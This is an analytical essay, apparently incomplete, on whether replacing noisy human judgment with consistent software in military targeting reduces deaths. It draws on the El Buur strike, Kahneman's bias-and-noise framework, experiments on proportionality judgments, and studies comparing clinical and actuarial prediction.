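# Does replacing inconsistent human judgment with consistent automated judgment reduce harm in lethal decisions?

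## The question and the two kinds of error

Armed forces use software to find and rank people and objects they may attack and, in some weapons, to attack them without a further human decision. One argument for this is consistency. Analysts and officers often disagree about the same evidence, so a person's death may depend on who was on duty. A program that gives the same answer to the same evidence would remove that variation, but it would also repeat any mistake whenever the same evidence recurred. Whether replacing human judgment with such a program saves lives depends on how large the errors of each are and on what else changes as a result.

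One strike illustrates human error. On 1 April 2018 the US military attacked a vehicle near El Buur, in central Somalia. The next day, according to The Intercept (2019), US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and, in its assessment, no civilians. But the dead included Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam Shilow Muse. A year later the command admitted two civilian deaths. According to PBS's *U.S. military admits civilian deaths in Somalia airstrike* (2019), the case came to light in a review that the head of the command ordered after Amnesty International challenged the command's figures.

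According to the military's own inquiry, which The Intercept obtained and the Pulitzer Center (2023) described, the team suddenly had to hurry after months of preparation. Its members argued about how many passengers were in the vehicle. They could not tell a man from a woman, and they missed the child, whose presence should have made them stand down. The inquiry, as quoted by the teaching site 1619 Education, also mentions "perceived pressure" to strike quickly. Several trained people watching one vehicle came to different counts, whereas a program that counts people in video would have returned the same number each time it ran. That would have settled the argument, but it would have saved the child only if the program had detected her.

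### From detection to attack

The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American manual on joint targeting, divides an attack on a target that appears at short notice into steps that begin with find, fix, track, target and engage. Finding means detecting a possible target, fixing means establishing where and what it is, and tracking means keeping it in view while others decide. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon, check the planned attack against the law and the commander's restrictions, and seek approval. That check includes proportionality, the rule of war that forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Someone engages, or fires, only after these steps. The dispute over the passengers near El Buur was about the identification and approval of the target, not the existence of the vehicle.

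These steps are part of a longer process. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published doctrines into four phases: commanders set goals, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, a unit carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Force is used only in the third phase, but the decision to use it can begin in either of the first two.

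A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve, and it can be used before, during or after a mission. Before a mission, it may propose a man as a target because his pattern of daily life resembles that of people already under suspicion. During the mission, it may track him. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile-phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given place. Afterwards, it may help estimate the damage. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. It operates only during the mission, using target profiles that people wrote beforehand. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

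The border between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is not firm. The American Patriot air-defence missile, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target it has selected. In July 2026, Tan complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The two do differ in how a mistake leads to a death. If the software wrongly classes a person or object as a lawful target (a false positive), an autonomous weapon will attack unless something stops it. With a decision-support system, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, nobody is harmed until a person accepts the output and acts on it.

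It is unclear how much protection human approval gives. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported testimony to Congress that human approval may not amount to control when software shortens the time available to intervene. Both kinds of system therefore raise the question of consistency, because both can replace variable judgment with fixed judgment. Greater consistency is a stated purpose of decision-support systems, along with speed and quality.

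### Bias and noise

Inconsistency is one of two kinds of error in judgment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call it noise and distinguish it from bias in their book *Noise*. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* illustrates the difference with teams of friends at a shooting arcade, where each friend fires one shot with the team's rifle. A biased team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the sight is bent, and anyone who has seen the first five can guess where a sixth would go. A noisy team's shots land all over the target.

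Bias here means the average error of a set of judgments, which pushes them all in one direction. It can result from prejudice but doesn't have to. Noise is unwanted variation among judgments that should be identical. Two commanders who work under different rules of engagement should sometimes decide differently, and that difference is not noise.

The authors divide noise into three kinds. Level noise is the difference between people's average severity: one analyst may judge most armed men to be fighters, while another judges very few to be. Pattern noise is the difference in how people read particular cases. Two analysts may approve the same number of strikes in a year but disagree about which ones, because one distrusts vehicles that travel at night and the other distrusts gatherings of young men. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who may clear a piece of footage in the morning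 and flag the same footage at the end of a long shift. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives civilian examples: judges who differ in how harsh they generally are towards bank robbers, underwriters who price one particular policy differently, and a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. A single program with fixed settings, given the same input, has none of the three.

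Noise is easier to measure than bias. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told the interviewer Evan Nesterak that an organisation can run a "noise audit" by giving many of its staff the same realistic case and comparing their answers, without knowing the correct one. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the audit found a difference of about 55 percent. Measuring bias requires knowing the correct answer, which may take a year to emerge after an air strike, or may never emerge. It is therefore much easier for an army to show that its software is consistent than to show that it is right.

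The two kinds of error combine in a simple way. Take each judgment's error, square it and average the squares. The result, the mean squared error, obeys an identity:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. The identity holds because each error is the bias *b* plus a deviation *d*, and the deviations average to zero. The average of (*b* + *d*)² is then *b*² plus the average of *d*², since the cross term 2*bd* also averages to zero. Kahneman told Nesterak that the equation is trivial but extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias.

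Suppose ten civilians are in a building, and four officers who study the same footage estimate 5, 11, 13 and 19. Their average is 12, so their bias is 2. Their noise, the standard deviation of their estimates, is 5. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared, or 4 + 25 = 29. A program that always counts four people too many has twice the officers' bias but no noise, so its mean squared error is only 16. If it always counts six too many, its error is 36, which is worse than the officers'. The two are equal when the program's bias is the square root of 29, about 5.4, which is more than two and a half times the officers' bias.

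The example is limited in two ways. First, squared error is a poor measure of deaths, partly because it ignores whether a count is too high or too low. A program that always counts four too few also has a squared error of 16, yet it would approve strikes that the first program would block. Second, the example compares the machine with one officer picked at random. If the four officers pooled their estimates, they would answer 12, with a squared error of 4, which is smaller than either program's. Automation is only one of several ways to reduce noise. Kahneman recommended a rule or an algorithm for fairly simple judgments, and a disciplined procedure for complex ones, in which people assess each aspect of a case separately before they form an overall view.

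### The argument for automation

With these terms the case for replacing human judgment comes down to four premises.

1. Human judgments about lethal force are noisy.
2. Automation removes the noise.
3. The bias that automation adds is smaller than the noise it removes.
4. Nothing else changes.

If all four premises hold, automated judgment produces less error, which should mean less harm. The third premise allows the machine's squared bias to exceed the humans' squared bias by any amount less than the squared noise, which is 25 in the example. The fourth, which is easy to overlook, assumes that the army makes no more attacks than before, that the same sorts of cases come up for decision, that people notice mistakes as readily as they used to, and that it makes no difference if one error recurs across many strikes at once.

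Harm here means deaths. It includes civilians killed in attacks, whether they were targeted by mistake or were near a lawful target, and soldiers killed by their own side. It also includes people who die because of a false negative, which is a real threat or lawful target classed as harmless. If these last deaths were left out, a weapon that never fired would appear to do no harm. Bo (2025) argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that avoiding false negatives is about as important as avoiding false positives, because the law of war is meant to balance military necessity against humanity.

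The roboticist Ronald Arkin, the best-known defender of automation on these grounds, claims in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that it may eventually be possible to build autonomous weapons that kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. He argues that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is unclear, and that it feels no fear or anger. It also need not fall into "scenario fulfillment", the habit of fitting new information to what one already believes, which Arkin blames for the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects such weapons "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until they could meet international standards. Elsewhere he limits their use to narrow missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and calls the present level of civilian casualties wholly unacceptable.

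The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller goes further. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he claims that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers ever will, because bias, emotion and exhaustion distort human decisions in combat. In a later defence, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he calls this a prediction that could fail. In his view, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can prove that the weapon complies at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons could meet that standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

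Much of what Arkin and Heller criticize in soldiers is bias, not noise. Fear that makes most soldiers shoot too early shifts the average, and a machine without fear would improve on them even if they all agreed with one another. Their case is therefore broader than the argument from consistency and could succeed where that argument fails. But it requires the machine to be less biased than people, while the argument from consistency allows it to be more biased.

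Their critics object on different grounds. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, claim that Heller compares real soldiers with imagined machines, and they call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day behave better "an article of faith". Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but argues that such targeting would still be unethical, for reasons that do not depend on its consequences. That objection may be right, but it does not address how many people die. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* rejects any direct comparison of machine and human reliability, arguing that reliability depends on who uses a system and where.

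Bo mainly argues that "humans versus machines" is the wrong comparison, since armies mostly combine the two and their errors mix. She also asks how anyone can compare machines' errors with soldiers' errors when statistics on the latter are lacking. Heller replies that psychologists have studied decisions under stress, and that extensive figures exist on how accurately soldiers shoot. Neither gives the average error of human targeting decisions, so Bo's objection stands on bias. It has less force against the first premise, because researchers can measure noise by having several people judge the same case, without a battlefield and without knowing who was right.

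## How much human judgments about killing vary

Researchers have tested the first premise, that human judgments about lethal force are noisy, by giving many people the same hypothetical attack and comparing their answers. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports a large experiment on proportionality, the legal rule that forbids excessive civilian harm but sets no numerical limit. The experiment tested whether people who know the rule well would arrive at similar limits on their own.

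The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes a survey of 289 academics in law and philosophy from 11 countries, 234 officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and was asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

The researchers tested for convergence, sensitivity and robustness. Convergence is whether experts who judge the same case give similar answers. Sensitivity is whether answers change when a relevant fact does, as they should if the target becomes more valuable. Robustness is how well people resist biases, such as the pull of an irrelevant detail. Poor convergence is noise, but poor sensitivity or robustness can be a shared bias, since a whole group may overlook the same fact and still agree perfectly.

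The main results concern the first two tests. Experts and officers, unlike the laypeople, did well on sensitivity, and they understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group's judgments converged reasonably well. Training seems to have taught them which facts matter and in which direction, but not how much those facts matter.

The co-author Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a researcher at the institute, described the gap as a missing coefficient. Written out, the rule would be:

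permitted civilian deaths = *k* × military value

He said of *k*, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be." Suppose two officers agree on the military value of every target, but one has a *k* of 2 and the other a *k* of 4. They rank all targets in the same order, but for a target with a value of 3, one permits 6 deaths and the other 12. Their disagreement about every attack on that target that would kill 7 to 12 people is level noise.

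Nationality also mattered. The level of agreement within each group differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, both in universities and in the armed forces, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers. If there is a right number of civilian deaths to tolerate, at least one of the two armies is wrong on average, though the experiment cannot show which. Neither army would discover this by comparing its own officers with one another, because such a noise audit cannot detect a bias they share.

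### Politics and the facts of the case

An earlier experiment linked part of the disagreement among lawyers to their politics. For *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), Sulitzeanu-Kenan and co-authors asked 331 Israeli legal experts to assess a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. About half were law graduates studying for a master's degree, and the rest worked in the public and private sectors.

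Each lawyer read one of 16 versions of the plan, chosen at random. The versions combined four goals with four levels of risk to other people. In order, the goals were punishment, preventing an attack, preventing a severe attack, and preventing a severe attack by killing more senior operatives. At the highest level of risk, the suspects were in a car in a city, and the plan did not mention capture. The second level added that capture was not feasible, the third moved the car out of the city, and the fourth replaced it with a motorcycle, which has less room for uninvolved passengers. The table shows how each step changed the probability that a lawyer would call the plan proportional.

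| Change in the plan | Effect, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal is prevention instead of punishment | +20.0 | Yes |
| The attack to be prevented is severe | −1.2 | No |
| The targets are senior operatives | +7.6 | No |
| Capture is not feasible | +13.6 | Borderline |
| The car is outside the city | +23.7 | Yes |
| A motorcycle replaces the car | +1.9 | No |

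The lawyers also placed themselves on a political scale, which in Israel runs mainly from hawks to doves on the conflict with the Arabs. The average probability of calling the plan proportional was 90.9 percent for hawks, 78.1 percent for the centre and 52.1 percent for doves. The gap between hawks and doves, 38.8 points, exceeds the effect of any single fact in the table. A randomly chosen hawk and dove judging the same plan would reach opposite verdicts at least about 39 times in 100, because the hawk would approve it that many more times than the dove.

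Yet hawks and doves started from different positions and adjusted to the facts by about the same amount, so this too looks like level noise. The researchers assigned the facts at random but could not assign the politics, so something else associated with being a hawk may explain part of the gap. They also suspect that politics has a larger effect on judgments about an imaginary case than about a real one.

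The experiment has some bearing on Kahneman's advice to break complex judgments into parts. The lawyers answered four questions before giving an overall rating: whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would achieve it, whether it did so with the least possible harm to human rights, and whether that harm was in proportion to the benefit. The law of war has traditionally required only the last, but in 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court required more for targeted killings. When a plan counted as proportional only if it passed on all four questions, the approval rate fell from about 76 percent to roughly half, but the gap between hawks and doves did not narrow. Because every lawyer answered all four questions, the experiment does not show how far apart they would have been with no procedure at all.

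### Errors that people share

In the table, the severity of the attack to be prevented made no measurable difference, although it is central to whether killing someone is worth the harm. The switch to a motorcycle made no measurable difference either, although it bears on the same danger that killed a mother and her child in a vehicle near El Buur. The researchers warn that the wording or the sample size may explain these results. If the lawyers really are indifferent to these factors, that is a bias that pooling many lawyers' answers would not remove, and a program that copied their judgments would reproduce it.

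Outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, is better established. The law of war tells investigators to consider only what a commander could have known at the time. In *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, Broude and Levy (2019) tested whether laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience can do this. Participants evaluated military decisions described in short texts, and knowing the result, especially the harm to civilians, generally changed their verdicts. Expertise reduced the effect somewhat, and people who had made operational decisions may be less prone to it than lawyers.

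The effect biases judgments within any one case, because the same known outcome pushes all the investigators the same way, and it adds noise across cases. If two commanders take an identical risk and only one of them kills a child, investigators may condemn that commander and clear the other because of luck. This complicates any comparison between people and machines, since an army that uses such verdicts to count its officers' mistakes will count some bad luck as bad judgment and miss reckless decisions that happened to end well.

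### Whether disagreement is always error

All three experiments gave participants the facts of each attack, which limits the findings more than the samples do. Participants did not have to work out from a video whether a man was carrying a rifle or how many people were in a car. Those questions have right answers, even if no one ever learns them, so when two analysts disagree, at least one is wrong. The experiments therefore show the most disagreement about how to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, a question that may have no single right answer, so it is less clear that this disagreement is error.

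The mathematics of noise shows what depends on this. Suppose officers' limits on civilian deaths for a certain target average *m*, with a standard deviation of *s*, and the right limit is *t*. Then:

mean squared error = (*m* − *t*)² + *s*²

A program that always used the officers' average, *m*, would remove *s*² from the error whatever the right limit, *t*, was. An army could therefore benefit by knowing only that a right limit exists, without knowing what it is.

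If the law instead permits a range of limits, the benefit can disappear. For example, any limit from 2 to 10 deaths might be reasonable for some target, and three officers might set their limits at 3, 6 and 9. All three limits are lawful, so a program fixed at their average of 6 corrects no error. If the third officer's limit were 15, a program fixed at the new average of 8 would correct that officer's error. An order never to exceed 10 would also correct it, and would still let the first officer stop at 3.

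The law seems to allow a range of judgments rather than require a single one. Military lawyers compare a commander's decision with what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the same information, and reasonable commanders can differ. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* argues that no formula can settle the matter. It grants some value to the popular proposal to treat all civilians identically, whether they belong to the attacker's side, the enemy's or neither, but finds it insufficient and at times misleading. Even an army that adopted the proposal would still have to decide how many civilian deaths a target justifies, because counting all civilians equally does not set that number.

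Three of the researchers behind the 2020 experiment, de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, argue in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) that the wide disagreement it found casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. They suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which asks how a person of good character would act. Many armed forces already teach virtues as a counterpart to rules, according to Ethik und Militär (2021), because rules are inflexible and soldiers who follow them without thinking may commit "crimes of obedience".

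On this view, two conscientious officers can set different limits without either being mistaken, and reviews should check how much care they took. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute drew a similar practical conclusion from the lack of agreement, that the law should concentrate on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. This is sensible, but the investigators would still be subject to outcome bias. Character is also hard to audit, since an army can more easily find out that an officer's limit is 15 than whether the officer is humane.

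One reply to all this does not depend on there being a right answer. Suppose a strike on a militia's command post would kill the ten civilians who live above it. The officer on duty on Monday would accept at most five civilian deaths to destroy the post, while the officer on duty on Tuesday would accept fifteen, so only the Tuesday officer would approve the strike. Both limits may be reasonable, but people in the same position should not face different odds of being killed because a different officer is on duty.

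This is a strong argument for a common limit, but it is about fairness, and it supports a limit of fifteen as much as a limit of five. Under either limit, the family's fate no longer depends on who is on duty, but they survive under the lower limit and die under the higher one. The higher limit is therefore worse for them than the roster, which gave them a chance of surviving. The number of people a common limit saves depends on where the army sets it.

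Armies do set such limits. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses one from US practice, the "Non-combatant Casualty Value", as its threshold for acceptable civilian harm. Immediately after Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-level commanders order attacks that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025). Israeli officers had been the more sparing group in the 2020 experiment, so individual officers' preferences may be a poor guide to the limit their army adopts in a war.

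Limits on civilian casualties can also be strict. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of American drone strikes in Pakistan, links the US requirement of "near certainty" to fewer civilian casualties and recommends extending it to declared war zones. The study notes that commanders could then call on drones less often to protect troops under fire, which would put soldiers at more risk. Software can apply either strict or permissive limits. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) notes that the parameters people code into targeting systems can make killing bystanders more or less acceptable.

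### Mercy, fear and revenge

Soldiers' judgments vary partly because some soldiers decline to kill when they are allowed to. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) collected five accounts by soldiers who had an enemy at their mercy. During the First World War, the poet Robert Graves saw through a telescopic sight a German taking a bath about 700 yards away. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man and handed the rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not fire at a man running along a trench holding up his trousers, partly because such a man was, he wrote, "visibly a fellow-creature".

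In the other three cases, soldiers spared an enemy they could have shot. Wilfred Owen wrote to his brother that nobody in his column offered to shoot a lone German who came running towards them, because he looked too funny. At Anzio in 1944, Raleigh Trevelyan told a soldier to scare off a German who was strolling about at sunrise, and a sergeant complained that the German would now give away their position. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant, had an Austrian officer in his sights when the officer lit a cigarette, and Lussu wanted one too. He thought it was his duty to fire, but neither he nor his corporal did.

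All five of these men were lawful targets. In Graves's case, two soldiers on the same side looked at the same German and decided differently, so whether he lived depended on who was holding the rifle. A noise audit would count that difference as unwanted variation, and a program that fired whenever the law allowed would remove it by killing all five men.

Walzer does not think the shots would have been wrong. He calls the refusals acts of kindness, in which soldiers did "less than is permitted". He considers sparing civilians a matter of justice, because civilians have a right not to be attacked. People can try to program the duties of justice into an automated system, but this sort of kindness goes beyond those duties and is prompted by details that the law treats as irrelevant, such as a bath or a cigarette.

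An army could turn some of this kindness into a rule. The code Francis Lieber drafted for the Union Army in the American Civil War forbade firing on sentries except to drive them in. A program could follow such an instruction more reliably than frightened men. But Walzer notes that attempts to confine war to soldiers who are actually fighting have never lasted. They favour the larger and better-equipped army, so the weaker side refuses to be bound by them.

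Others doubt that this mercy deserves protecting. Daniel Restrepo argued that "naked soldiers" should be immune from attack. Zając (2022), in *Spare Not a Naked Soldier*, replies that a vulnerable soldier can still be dangerous. A fighter who cannot defend himself against a drone may be terrorising the villagers around him. Eating, washing and sleeping keep a soldier fit to fight, so he is still taking part in the war while he does them. If a sniper spares him, he will probably be fighting again soon, and other people may be harmed as a result.

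Zając's point about other victims is sound, but it leaves open how often sparing a soldier leads to other deaths. Five stories, all from men who went on to write about them, are also not enough to establish how common such mercy is. Orwell thought it happened all the time, and Walzer wondered what his evidence was. The comparison also has a gap, because it does not count the lawful killing of enemy soldiers as harm. A machine that shot every bathing soldier would therefore look no worse than one that spared them all, and it might look better if any of the spared men later killed someone.

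When civilians are near the target, restraint does lower the death count, but it has to be weighed against variation that raises it. Arkin and Heller want machines because soldiers are frightened, angry and exhausted. These states can vary between soldiers, or within one soldier during a shift, which makes them noise. After a bad day they can also affect a whole unit at once, which shifts the average and is bias. A fixed program would remove the effects of both revenge and mercy. Whether that saves civilians depends on which kinds of attack are most common.

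Suppose an army's limit is 10 civilian deaths per attack. A third of its officers refuse to kill more than 5, a third keep to the limit, and a third, angry after recent losses, will go up to 15. Each group receives an equal share of the plans. In one month, 30 plans would each kill 6 civilians and 6 plans would each kill 12. Two thirds of the officers approve the smaller attacks, so 20 go ahead and kill 120 people. Only the angry third approve the larger ones, so 2 go ahead and kill 24, bringing the total to 144. Software that approved every plan within the limit would carry out all 30 smaller attacks and kill 180. It would prevent every attack over the limit but kill 36 more people. If the month instead had 6 smaller plans and 30 larger ones, the officers would still kill 144 people and the software would kill 36.

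| Civilian deaths in a month | 30 plans that kill 6, and 6 that kill 12 | 6 plans that kill 6, and 30 that kill 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers decide alone | 144 | 144 |
| Software approves everything within the limit | 180 | 36 |
| Software blocks attacks over the limit, and officers may refuse the rest | 120 | 24 |

The fewest civilians die under the last arrangement in both months, because it removes only the decisions that break the limit. The table counts only people killed in the attacks, so this advantage is smaller than it looks if the targets whom the sparing officers refuse to attack go on to kill others.

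## What formulas gained over experts in prediction studies

Officers and lawyers disagree widely about lethal force, but a fixed rule would not necessarily do better. A rule removes inconsistency, but it may also be cruder than the people it replaces. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied which effect is larger by comparing experts' case-by-case judgments with actuarial predictions, which come from a fixed formula or table. Most of this work has been in hospitals, universities and courts, where the outcomes eventually become known.

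Such a formula can be very simple. Suppose a court predicts which defendants will fail to return for trial by giving each one two points for every court date missed in the past and one point for being under 25, and it detains anyone with four points or more. A 23-year-old who has missed one date has three points and is released. With two missed dates, the same person would have five points and be detained. Somebody has to choose which facts count, how many points each is worth and where to set the threshold, but after that any clerk who scores the same defendant will get the same total.

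*Psychological AI* describes how to build rules for this decision. Software selects a few useful facts, a regression (a standard method of fitting weights to past cases) gives each fact a weight, and the builder rounds the weights. Rounding can improve predictions about new defendants because the exact weights partly reflect chance patterns in the past cases.

### Seventy years of comparisons

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, in which "clinical" means by expert judgment. By then, about 20 studies had compared experts with formulas, and the formula did at least as well in every one, according to Grove and Meehl's later review, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. That review covered 136 studies on a wide range of subjects, and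 the formula was almost always equal or superior. In a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies that the experts won at no more than 5 percent.

Across 67 studies from 56 years of research on mental health practitioners, formulas were only modestly more accurate than the practitioners on average, and 13 percent more accurate in the most rigorous group of studies. The gap varied with the outcome being predicted, the source of the data and the type of formula. Formulas also beat clinicians at predicting violence by people with mental disorders, the closest of these tasks to judging whether someone is a threat. But both methods improved only a little between 1970 and 2000, and the published results varied widely.

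"Equal or superior" includes ties. A hospital may accept a tie because a formula costs less than a psychologist. But a tie counts against the argument that consistency saves lives, because the formula removed the experts' noise and was still no more accurate.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that differences between doctors and formulas in diagnosis probably come from different thresholds. Some of the formulas' apparent wins and losses may therefore not reflect differences in accuracy. A rule that sends more patients for treatment will miss fewer sick people and treat more healthy ones, even if it is no better than the doctors at telling them apart. Which method is preferable then depends on how much harm a false positive does.

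### What consistency alone is worth

A formula fitted to past outcomes has two advantages over an expert. It is consistent, and its builders have learned from those outcomes which facts matter. The argument from consistency relies only on the first advantage, so it needs evidence that separates the effects of the two.

Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings that predicted them from the scores, without using the patients' true diagnoses. Each formula modeled how one psychologist tended to weigh the scores, but weighed them the same way for every patient. Psychologists call this technique bootstrapping.

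When Goldberg compared the models with the true diagnoses, 86 percent of them were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Part of this advantage could have come from fitting and testing the models on the same patients, but when he built them from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

The result seems odd, because a copy ought to be no better than the original. Goldberg explained it with an equation, which can be simplified. Let accuracy be the correlation between the predictions and the true diagnoses, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Let *A* be the accuracy of the model, *R* the correlation between the model's predictions and the psychologist's ratings, and *V* the accuracy that the psychologist gains from insights the model cannot capture, such as a telling combination of two scores. Then:

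accuracy of the psychologist = *A* × *R* + *V*

gain from using the model = *A* × (1 − *R*) − *V*

The model removes everything in the ratings that does not follow the psychologist's usual weights, which is mostly error but includes some insight. For the typical psychologist, *A* was 0.31, *R* was 0.77 and *V* was about 0.046. Using the model therefore gained 0.31 × 0.23, or about 0.071, and lost 0.046, for a net gain of 0.025. This is close to the rise from 0.28 to 0.31 that Goldberg observed.

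| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Actuarial formula | 0.44 |

The actuarial formula added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others. It beat the typical psychologist by 0.16. Consistency explains about 0.03 of that, less than a fifth, and the rest came from a better choice and weighting of the scores. Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings gained 0.07, more than twice as much as modelling one of them, and a model of the average did slightly worse than the average itself. Goldberg pointed out that pooling is very inefficient because every expert has to judge every case, but a few more opinions may be worth the time when the decision is whether to kill someone.

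In one respect these figures understate what consistency can do. The psychologists had to spread their ratings over the same fixed distribution, so none could call more patients psychotic than another. That ruled out level noise, the kind the experiments on proportionality mostly found. Each model also kept its psychologist's own weights. An army that replaced all its officers' judgments with one rule would remove both kinds of difference.

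The result would then depend on picking a good rule. Goldberg's models of individual psychologists ranged in accuracy from 0.16 to 0.43, and he found no dependable way to identify the best psychologist without knowing the diagnoses. An army that automated one respected analyst's judgment could end up with a rule anywhere in such a range. Modelling a group is safer, but it doesn't protect against a bias that the whole group shares.

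### Equal weights

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, doubted that bootstrapping works by distilling an expert's wisdom, and he tested the idea with his colleague Bernard Corrigan. They chose the size of each fact's weight at random but kept its direction, so that better test scores still counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports the results for five tasks. The figures are again correlations with the true answer, and the last column is for weights that researchers fitted to outcomes and then tested on new cases.

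| Task | Typical judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
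| Artificial values given to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | n/a |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights beat those models in all five tasks, so the experts' own weights were worth little. This is partly because quite different weights give similar rankings as long as every fact counts in the right direction. For example, if *X* and *Y* are unrelated facts on the same scale, a rule that counts *X* twice and *Y* once gives totals that have a 0.80 correlation with those from a rule that counts *Y* twice and *X* once.

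Equal weights even beat fitted weights in three of the four tasks for which Dawes had results for both. Fitted weights are unstable when there are few cases to learn from, and Dawes said they can need as many as 15 or 20 cases for every fact in the formula. The study that predicted grades had 90 students and 10 facts, or nine students per fact.

Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died, expert doctors examined biopsies, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had coded did.

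In the strike near El Buur, the team miscounted the passengers and failed to notice the child. Dawes leaves counting and observation to people, and no method of combining the evidence would have corrected these errors. A formula would have helped only if the team had noted the signs of a child and then given them too little weight. Software that detects people in video also takes over the work of producing the inputs. The studies that Dawes reviewed offer no support for that, because in those studies humans chose and prepared the facts.

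He knew of one published case in which bootstrapping had failed, and the failure depended on how the data were scaled. Forty-three loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, and models of their judgments classified 72 percent correctly. Some of the ratios had very uneven distributions. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and reanalysed the data, 72 percent of the models were more accurate than the loan officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.

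One of Dawes's examples concerns lethal force. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that would be more likely to stop a person from shooting back. Opponents said it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers wanted stopping power, a low risk of serious injury and a low risk to bystanders, but they could not agree on how to weigh these aims, so the researchers weighted them equally. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each aim. The bullet chosen this way had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders, and the city council accepted it.

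The Denver dispute resembles the one about proportionality, where officers agree on which facts matter but not on how much each one matters. Equal weights settled the Denver dispute easily because one bullet was better than the old one in every respect. But for a strike that would destroy a command post and kill ten civilians, "equal weight" means nothing until someone has put military value and civilian deaths on a common scale.

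### Bail decisions in New York

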